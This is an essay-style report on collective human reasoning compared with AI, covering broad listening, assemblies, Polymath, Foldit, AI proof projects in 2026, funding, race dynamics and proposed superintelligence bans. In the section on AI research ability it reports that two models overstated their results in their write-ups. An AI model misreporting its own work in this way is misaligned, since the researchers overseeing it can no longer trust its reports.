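Japan is trying to use AI to consult people on a larger scale. In *broad listening*, people write whatever they like, and software extracts their points, groups similar ones and maps them. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, used the method when he ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent and received more than 150,000 votes.

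The Tokyo Metropolitan Government then used broad listening to develop its strategy for 2050. nishio's *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, written during the consultation, reported 11,622 submissions, from which the software had extracted 12,102 points. That is a lot for officials to read, but fewer than one in a thousand of Tokyo's residents sent one. A map of submissions shows what people brought up but not how many others agree, which a Polis conversation does show. To judge whether the government acted on the submissions, residents would need to know which parts of the strategy changed because of them.

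Anno's party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026, as The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) reports. The party also promised government chatbots and self-driving buses, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about broad listening.

AI summaries introduce their own errors. When vTaiwan's volunteers used AI to tidy up participants' comments, it replaced a local word for a driver with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters". The word can also mean someone who collects cash for fraudsters. Participants now vote on whether AI summaries represent them accurately.

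Ordinary assemblies are also still being held and proposed. Pilots in Colchester and Cyprus in 2026 produced 32 recommendations on housing, according to EU-CIEMBLY's *Policy Brief 3*, though it is too early to expect results. In June 2026, a member of Ireland's parliament called for a citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*).

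Many of these schemes depend on a friendly government. A study of civic technology in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, found that partnerships with government were vulnerable to "shifting political wills".

### Opening the vote to everyone

Online voting could extend participation from an assembly of a hundred people to a million or more. From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its rules and promised to obey the result if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012, 668,872 people voted, and 88 per cent of them opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing these votes. But Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was under 0.1 per cent, and the company went ahead with the changes.

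*Delegated voting*, also called liquid democracy, is meant to help people who lack the time to study every question. Members can vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. Members can take their vote back at any time. Germany's Pirate Party used such a system from 2010. A few members collected large numbers of votes, and at one point a linguistics professor held well over a hundred. Christoph Carl Kling and colleagues studied the party's records and found that these "super-voters" usually sided with the majority, so they overturned few decisions.

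Concentrated votes can still make a group less accurate, even when people delegate to someone better informed than themselves. Among 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. If 50 of them delegate to a member who is right 70 per cent of the time, she has 51 votes and decides every vote, so the group is right only 70 per cent of the time. In two experiments, Alessandra Casella and colleagues found that groups that could delegate did worse than groups in which everybody voted.

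In many cryptocurrency projects, holders of the project's token vote on its rules and spending, with one vote per token. The analysis firm Chainalysis found in 2022 that, across ten large projects of this kind, fewer than 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. This is hardly surprising when people can buy votes, and it makes the projects easy to capture:

- In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get a two-thirds majority in a project called Beanstalk, voted to send themselves its funds and repaid the loan, all within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.
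- In July 2024 a group of large holders in the lending project Compound won a vote to put about $24 million of its money into a scheme that they ran. The result was 682,191 tokens to 633,636, so only about 13 per cent of all tokens voted. The group dropped the plan after an outcry.

These systems are decentralised on paper, but in practice they often have fewer real decision-makers than a citizens' assembly.

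### Does democracy make countries richer?

The record for whole countries is longer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson compared 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump and might have recovered anyway, so the economists compared countries whose income had followed a similar path in the preceding years. They also used the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, which can push a country towards it for reasons unrelated to its own economy.

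Both methods indicated that democracy raised incomes. After 25 years, a country that became democratic had an income per person about 20 per cent higher than it would have had otherwise, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The main challenge is that this average may hide large differences between countries. When Markus Eberhardt let the effect vary by country, the average was roughly half as large and depended on which countries and years he included. Another concern is that the regional waves can coincide with other economic changes. When communism collapsed in eastern Europe, for instance, countries changed their economies and governments at the same time.

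Even the full 20 per cent wouldn't show that voters make wise decisions. Acemoglu and his co-authors found signs that democracies invest more, educate more children and have less unrest. A government might pursue all three because it fears losing the next election, whether or not the public understands economics.

### Are the many wiser than the few?

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that inclusive decisions should, over time, be better than those of any select group. Her reasoning is roughly that nobody knows what problems a country will face in the next few decades, so nobody can pick the right experts in advance. Groups that see a problem in different ways are less likely to get stuck, as Hong and Page's theorem suggests. In her view, the surest way to get that variety is to include everybody, or a random sample if everybody is too many to hold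 a discussion. She adds that majority voting then removes many of the remaining mistakes, for the reasons Condorcet gave. Landemore now favours assemblies chosen by lot, with real power to make laws.

In *Debating Democracy*, which the two wrote together, the philosopher Jason Brennan replies that the theorems don't describe real voters. One vote almost never changes an election, so people have little reason to learn about policy, and most don't. Voters also tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't cancel out the errors. Most people underestimate the benefits of foreign trade, for example. Different perspectives help only if the people who hold them know enough to recognise a better answer.

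Landemore can accept much of this as a description of elections and still defend assemblies, because their members have the time and motive to learn. America in One Room and the Irish assembly on abortion give her some support. Ordinary people with good information and a few days to think change their minds, and not just toward their own party's position.

But that supports briefing people well, and doesn't show that a hundred randomly chosen people would make better decisions than a hundred equally well-briefed officials. Testing this would mean giving both groups the same decisions, with results that could be checked later, such as whether a new hospital cut waiting times, and comparing how well they did over several years. Until then, the argument that assemblies are fair is stronger than the argument that they decide wisely.

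## Collaborative science and mathematics compared with AI

It can take years to find out whether an assembly chose the right hospital plan, but scientists and mathematicians can often check an answer much sooner. Organised groups of people and AI systems have sometimes worked on the same kinds of problem. People were better than AI at predicting protein shapes and checking long proofs until recently, but are now far behind.

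### Foldit and the monkey virus

A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 2008 researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a chain on the screen and score more points for physically plausible shapes.

Foldit's best-known success was helping to find the structure of an enzyme from a virus that gives monkeys a disease like AIDS. HIV needs a similar enzyme to mature, so the structure could help people design drugs. Biologists had grown crystals of the enzyme and recorded how they scattered X-rays, but working out a structure from the scattering pattern requires a starting model that is roughly right. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) report in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* that every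 existing model of a related enzyme failed. Foldit players then made more than a million new models, and one was close enough for software to work out the rest. The players needed three weeks for a problem that had stumped scientists for over ten years, according to *Gamers succeed where scientists fail* (2011).

The game's players produced a million models, but The Scientist's *Public Solves Protein Structure* credits the solution to a small team called The Contenders, whose members lived on at least three continents. Opening the game to the public was partly a way to find a few very good players whom no laboratory would have known to hire.

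*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a 2016 contest in which a team of Foldit players built a more accurate structure from X-ray data than trained crystallographers, undergraduates or automatic software did. Players have also invented proteins that don't exist in nature. They made more than ten million designs, and of the 146 that researchers tested, 56 folded properly (*Recent advances in de novo protein design*).

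### After AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold took over Foldit's original task of predicting a natural protein's shape from its sequence. It beat dozens of research groups in the field's main competition in 2018, and a redesigned version won by a much larger margin in 2020. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

Foldit's staff added AlphaFold to the game in 2021 as a tool for players who design proteins. In *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, staff member bkoep reviewed 148 designs that the laboratory had tested in 2019, of which 56 had worked. If the laboratory had skipped every design with an AlphaFold confidence below 80 per cent, it would have kept 50 of the 56 successful designs and run at least 65 fewer tests.

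AlphaFold relied heavily on organised human science. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection to which biologists have been adding structures since 1971, and Foldit players now help to correct that collection. In *Is FoltId still useful to scientists?*, a new player, hikerguy62, asked whether people could still make an impact. A staff member named two current kinds of puzzle: correcting structures that scientists had got slightly wrong, and designing small molecules that might become drugs.

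*Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) gives results for the first 58 repairs, each of which attracted about 80,000 submissions. Starting from the players' best version improved the overall quality score in 43 cases. But that score measures things like overlapping atoms, which the game already rewards players for avoiding. The match to the original X-ray data, a more independent test, showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. Some of the winning entries also came entirely from scripts and automated tools, so better software might make the players unnecessary. The paper ends by calling humanity the greatest untapped potential for science, but 58 repairs are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

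There is even less evidence on drugs. In *Drugit*, players proposed several thousand molecules over ten rounds, and a crystal structure confirmed that one of them attached to its target as the player had intended. An amateur can therefore have a sound idea about a drug molecule, but one success is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone with an idea, however small, to help solve a research problem in the comments on his blog. The first problem concerned a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. If you fill a fixed share of the squares on a board with enough dimensions, you are certain to complete a line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. The group had found one after six weeks and some 800 comments,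 according to Browne's *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*.

The eighth project began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved any such limit before, and Zhang hadn't tried to make his as small as possible. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), the participants' account, describes a production line of five groups. Some groups improved Zhang's estimates of how evenly the primes are spread. Another used each improvement to lower a number called k. The last group searched for the narrowest suitable pattern of k whole numbers, whose width became the new limit.

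| Limit on the gap | Who proved it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang, alone | May 2013 |
| 4,680 | Polymath, first phase | Summer 2013 |
| 600 | James Maynard, alone | Late 2013 |
| 246 | Polymath with Maynard, second phase | Spring 2014 |

Maynard had already brought the limit down from 4,680 to 600 by himself before the second phase, which is often credited with the whole drop to 246. His method didn't need the new estimates about primes, which were the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the group's. It therefore made the months the group had spent perfecting those estimates unnecessary for lowering the limit. Terence Tao, who led the project, had been reaching conclusions similar to Maynard's on his own. Individuals made both of the big advances, and the group was very good at improving on them.

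In 2010, a Polymath group took up a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in the 1930s about infinite sequences of +1 and −1. The group had stalled by 2012. Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015, using some of the group's arguments.

### Why the model did not spread

In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) count 16 Polymath projects, six of which led to a peer-reviewed paper. Between 57 and 199 people posted in each of the five projects they studied, but in four of them the most active tenth of participants wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. The eighth Polymath project had perhaps one or two dozen active members. One of them, Emmanuel Kowalski, thought it felt closer to an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join.

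That freedom was still useful. Gargiulo and colleagues found that a single post by an occasional visitor could turn the discussion in a new direction, and that nobody could have predicted which visitor would do it. But they measured a post's influence by whether later posts adopted its mathematical terms, which isn't quite the same as helping with the proof.

Career concerns were a large part of the problem. Pace Nielsen joined the eighth project before he had tenure, and knew that his university might give him no credit for it. Maynard, who had no permanent job, had the same worry. Gowers told Browne that the incentives don't reward a small contribution to a big project, and that a project tends to need a leader with a large online following. Participants also had to make their mistakes in public and leave them visible. One posted several attempted proofs of a claim that turned out to be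 false.

More contributors also meant more mistakes, and a moderator had to find them by hand. According to *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026), this checking was the bottleneck that persuaded Tao the collaborative model wouldn't scale. Kowalski checked the first prime-gaps paper line by line and found only one minor error, but he doubted that such a long paper would have been as reliable without someone like Tao in charge.

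Few problems suit Polymath-style collaboration. The prime-gaps project had a number that everyone could watch fall, and parts that people could improve separately. Tao told Scientific American that famous conjectures may suit the method less well, because experts already know all the dead ends. In *Polymath News and AI* (April 2026), Kalai announced plans to revive the Polymath projects by combining them with AI.

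### Twenty-two million questions

Tao's remedy for the bottleneck was Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a project can take work from strangers without trusting them. In November 2023 he asked volunteers to help translate into Lean a proof that he, Gowers and two others had just finished. He split the argument into pieces of about five lines for people to claim, and they finished in about three weeks. Johan Commelin, who directs Lean's main library, pointed out that Tao's fame had attracted much of the help, and that it still wasn't clear how the profession would credit such work.

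In September 2024 Tao launched a project to find new results in this way. It concerned rules for combining two things, such as x∘y = y∘x, which means that order doesn't matter. Some rules imply others, but a single example can prove that one rule doesn't imply another. If x∘y is the average of x and y, order doesn't matter but grouping does, because (0∘0)∘4 is 2 while 0∘(0∘4) is 1. So x∘y = y∘x doesn't imply (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z).

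*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people worked out whether each of the 4,694 simplest rules implied each of the others. Together they had answered all 22,028,942 questions by 14 April 2025, less than seven months after the project began. Only about 600,000 answers needed their own proof. The rest followed by logic, since if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A few dozen questions were much harder, and the hardest took several months and 4,000 lines of code.

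Software assigned each task to one person at a time and checked the result. Many of the informal proofs contained real errors, which Lean caught. Lean can't verify that a statement is the one people meant to prove, so the organisers still had to review the statements. The programmers in the relay trial described earlier had no similar checker to catch their faulty line of code.

Most of the routine proofs came from automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules and are much older than modern AI. The volunteers had hoped for more from language models, but found them little use on the difficult cases. The project is therefore good evidence for what people can do with ordinary software. However, when the volunteers asked the same questions about finite systems only, they could not settle one implication, and it was still undetermined in March 2026 (*Implication semilattice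 of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026)).

### What AI agents did in 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what used to take weeks or months, though no single result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough".

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If every agent worked throughout, that is about 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person.

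Credit for the idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force.

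If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that began with people, and the result is weaker evidence that AI can find such plans by itself. Either way, the agents produced an enormous amount of correct mathematics in under four days. The argument over credit would have been easier to settle in a Polymath project. Gowers thought there would be little danger of anyone stealing an idea if people worked in the open, because everybody could see where it came from.

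Fermat's Last Theorem allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI both set out to translate a proof of it into a form a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London began in 2024 with five years of funding and adopted the Equational Theories Project's system for sharing out tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version, written in 11 days by dozens of AI agents under one researcher (Anthropic, November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

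The following month the company Axiom Math announced a checked version of a far longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, worked through about 15,000 pages in 24 days. They found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. In 2012 a human team led by Georges Gonthier finished checking one early part of the classification, a 255-page proof, after six years. At that pace the whole classification would have taken them about 350 years, though they spent much of their time building basic tools that later projects could reuse.

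The classification is one of the great achievements of collective human reasoning. About a hundred mathematicians found it over roughly half a century, while the agents only had to check it.

The AI projects were organised much like Tao's. In both, someone divides the work, many workers attempt the pieces, and a program accepts or rejects each attempt by fixed rules. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes Tao's rule that the amount of AI you can use before it produces "slop" depends on how strict your checking is. The AI projects also had the advantages of agents described earlier, which are speed, easy copying and falling cost.

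Human projects leave a record of how people reached a theorem, as well as the theorem itself. Tao argues in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* that AI-assisted proofs often lack any account of how somebody found them, which is much of what other mathematicians learn from. An undergraduate in Memphis who followed the prime-gaps project without posting said it had given him a way into a new subject.

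### Harder ideas and larger teams

People are also getting less out of each hour of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares the growth of the American economy with the amount of research behind it, and calculates that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

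Like the earlier estimates of scientific decline, these figures can't show how much of the decline comes from harder problems and how much from worse organisation. But even a reform that doubled what every researcher achieved would offset only about 13 years of decline.

Bigger teams would not necessarily help either. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They treated a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the work it was based on. Larger teams produced steadily less disruptive work than smaller ones, but did more to develop ideas that others had started. The measure is flawed because a paper with a long list of references gives later papers more chances to cite one of them. But the work on prime gaps followed the same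 pattern. Someone with money for a thousand researchers should probably fund many small groups, and bring in a large one when someone makes a breakthrough that others can improve.

### Where AI is still weak

The AI results in mathematics came from problems with a precise statement and a strict checker. AI has done much worse when it has had to choose its own direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

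In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had already answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

For now, people seem clearly better than AI at deciding what is worth trying when they can't immediately check whether they are right. But this evidence covers only one training method and two research questions, and the language models that were of little use to Tao's volunteers in 2024 had far more capable successors within two years, so I wouldn't rely on this gap lasting.

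### What people could discover without advanced AI

People who gave up advanced AI could keep Lean and the older theorem provers, and under Aguirre's version of a halt they could keep AlphaFold too. With those tools, fifty volunteers can settle millions of small, checkable questions in about seven months. Several such projects a year seem realistic to me if somebody paid the organisers and universities gave the volunteers credit. Groups could also keep improving other people's breakthroughs, as Polymath did for prime gaps in about a year.

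Repair work would be slow. Foldit released its 58 correction puzzles one at a time and kept each open for a week, a rate of about 52 a year. The databank that receives the results has more than 180,000 entries. Most don't need a player's attention, and with more players Foldit could run several puzzles at once, but in 2021 most of its science puzzles had fewer than 100 people working on them at a time. Checking a proof as long as the classification would probably take people decades, even with today's tools.

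Nobody can predict when the breakthroughs would come. The Erdős puzzle was open for about eighty years before Tao solved it, and the Navier–Stokes prize went unclaimed for a quarter of a century before the agents spent 88 hours on the problem. Giving up advanced AI would cause the longest delays on problems like Navier–Stokes, where a computer can check the answer and no laboratory work is needed. The delays would be shorter in medicine, where a new drug has to go through years of trials whoever thought of it.

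## Whether money, people and law could be redirected

Someone who would accept slower discoveries in return for safety or self-government still has to explain how society could redirect effort from advanced AI to collective human reasoning. Most of that effort is controlled by companies that expect to profit from AI, in countries that see one another as rivals.

### How far apart the budgets are

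*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals the figures that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have given investors, and puts their combined capital spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

The Wikimedia Foundation's budget is about $208 million, according to an op-ed in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. Nobody seems to publish a total for public deliberation. The nearest figure is the $11.1 million budget of the Open Government Partnership, which presses governments to be more open and consult the public (*Board Approved Budget FY 2026-2027*, 2026). One of the larger forecasting grants is $2.75 million to improve the Metaculus website, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development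 (2024)*.

| | Amount | How long the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | about $730 billion | 1 year |
| Wikimedia Foundation's yearly budget | $208 million | 2.5 hours |
| Open Government Partnership's yearly budget | $11.1 million | 8 minutes |
| Grant to Metaculus | $2.75 million | 2 minutes |

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Wikipedia's budget leaves out the unpaid work of its editors. Older collective reasoning institutions also have far more money than newer ones such as Wikipedia. The world spends well over $2 trillion a year on research and development, for example, though some of that is research on AI. The proposal, however, would expand the newer institutions.

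Collective reasoning projects couldn't absorb much of the money. France's climate convention cost a little over €5 million, so 1 per cent of the four companies' spending would pay for more than a thousand such conventions a year. A tenth of 1 per cent would be $730 million, three and a half times the Wikimedia Foundation's budget. Extra money also might not reach the people who do the reasoning. According to the op-ed in The Signpost, the Foundation tries to do too many things itself and spends $114 million on salaries.

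Not even a tenth of 1 per cent of the money is about to be redirected. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of forecasting's most sympathetic funders, announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund. Its *Request for Proposals*, which had invited projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, now warns that fewer applicants will get money than first planned. Coefficient Giving may still pay for forecasting through other programmes.

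### What could move

AI chips would be of little use for collective reasoning. They are built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which a citizens' assembly doesn't need. They could run tools such as the Habermas Machine, but such tools need only a tiny fraction of the chips. Companies have already paid for the chips they own, so a shift could redirect only the money for future orders.

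Some AI researchers could move to work on collective reasoning. People who can design a ranking algorithm or a large experiment would be useful to Community Notes or a forecasting tournament. A few AI company employees support a ban on superintelligence, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two of them, an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer. But assemblies are short of good moderators and of officials who will act on the results, and AI labs employ few of either. Most researchers would also take a large pay cut.

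Investors can move their money, but they put it where they expect a return. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its shares still fell almost 13 per cent in a day because total revenue and profit were below forecasts, as Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Investors may well lose patience with spending on that scale. If they do, they will buy other shares or bonds, and none of the money will go to Wikipedia unless somebody donates it or a government taxes it.

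### Why private money goes to AI

A company with a better model can charge for it and cut off anyone who doesn't pay. Better public judgement, by contrast, is a *public good*, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

Suppose a city of a million people could hold an assembly for $5 million, and the improved flood plan it produced would be worth $20 to each resident, or $20 million in total. A resident who gives $5 gets the same protection as a neighbour who gives nothing, and her $5 almost certainly won't decide whether the assembly takes place. Most people therefore wait for others to pay, and no investor can collect the $20 million.

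Some products of collective reasoning make money. Prediction exchanges charge fees, and investors buy forecasts. But an investor who pays for a forecast usually wants to keep it private, and the exchanges earn much of their income from bets on sport.

Governments normally pay for public goods through taxes, and they could do so here without stopping any AI project. Noema's essay on reverse alignment suggests *advance market commitments*, in which funders promise to buy a product before anybody has made it. The American government used them to speed up Covid vaccines. They would suit a product that a buyer can specify, such as a way to prove your age online without giving your name, but it is much harder to write a contract for wiser public decisions. The essay also notes that most of the "smart cities" coalitions of a decade ago struggled to deliver, and that experts from different fields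 often find they disagree about what problem they are solving.

### Why rivals keep building

Suppose two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The table shows one country's score for each outcome, where higher is better. The other country's scores mirror these.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You build | 4 | 1 |

Building gets you 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Building is therefore better for you whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. If you both build, you each get 1, when you could each have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

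Inspections can change the answer. Suppose both countries have promised to hold back, and inspectors would discover a secret project with probability p, early enough for the other country to catch up. A country that cheats then expects

4(1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p,

which is less than 3 if p is more than a third. So even mediocre inspectors could keep the two countries honest. But if building alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the inspectors would have to catch at least 78 per cent of secret projects. President Trump seems to see the prize in those terms. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Inspections also work only if each country expects the other to keep its promise. If both expect cheating, both will build.

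Fear could do the same job without inspectors. Suppose both governments believe that each project has a separate 10 per cent chance of destroying both countries, an outcome they score at −10. The average scores become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | −1 |
| You build | 2.6 | −1.09 |

Holding back is now the better choice whether or not the rival builds, though only slightly better if it does. Yudkowsky and Soares are relying on this kind of fear to produce a treaty, but both governments have to be afraid. With the same scores, a government that put the risk at 1 per cent would build regardless of what its rival did.

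Unlike in the tables, countries in a real race move many times and can watch each other build data centres, which gives them chances to slow down in small, matching steps. But companies in the same country are racing too. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Both statements fit the first table, but neither commits the speaker to act unless somebody arranges for the others to stop.

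### Limits on computing power, liability and bans

Aguirre would begin with computing power. Companies would have to measure and report how much they use to train and run AI, and governments would cap the amount allowed for each. He thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Inspectors could follow the chips through the supply chain, and manufacturers could build limits into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. He also calls the approach flexible, because companies could keep innovating and making money from AI within the limits.

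The main problem with a cap on training computation is that better algorithms need less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation required to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 64 times the cap today could be trained within it after four years, and one that needs about 33,000 times the cap could be after ten. To keep such models out of reach, governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it began to cover ordinary computers.

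A cap would slow this progress too, because researchers often need large experiments to find better methods. But progress would continue, so Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI. That ban would be harder to enforce than a cap, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect ideas shared by email.

Aguirre's other main tool is strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care, while developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for dangerous designs. Liability could work well for harms in the millions or billions of dollars, but it can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy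 limits what the company can lose.

Governments can also act on a single product very quickly. Noema's essay describes how in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and within hours the company had switched them off for every customer. Anthropic could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. It could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

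### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive AI bill that Congress has seen. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Cappelletti reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

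The ban covers more than its name suggests. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That would cover AGI, which the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would allow.

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and would probably dislike any such law, but this criticism follows from the sponsors' own words. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all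 AI, so the sponsors would need to define the banned systems more carefully.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" to ban *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might even win Republican votes. This narrower ban wouldn't affect most users, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement, which the first bill doesn't do. AI already writes most of the code at some labs, and it is hard to say when a programming assistant becomes a system that improves itself.

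The first bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and he has spoken against a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

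Milder laws have better prospects. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to federal testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have joined in opposing them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop their construction until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. Stopping construction is easy to check, though it wouldn't affect existing data centres.

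### Polls and declarations

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent said it was moving too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys it compared. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

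Few people seem to base their vote on AI. An analysis by Transformer found that AI decided few contests in November outside some local races and ballot measures. Opinion on AI also differs between countries, which matters for a treaty. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

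Chinese officials have begun to sound more worried. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If the leadership shares that fear, China's scores may be moving from the first table towards the last one. But China hasn't offered to stop building, and one essay is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

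Countries and companies have committed to very little in international declarations so far. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared warnings could eventually help countries trust one another, but the text includes no penalty for building advanced AI.

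Representative Ro Khanna has asked for something closer to what the payoff tables require, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

### Technologies that societies held back

Aguirre points out that humanity has already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and human bioengineering, among other things. These cases show that restraint is possible, but some resemble AI much more than others.

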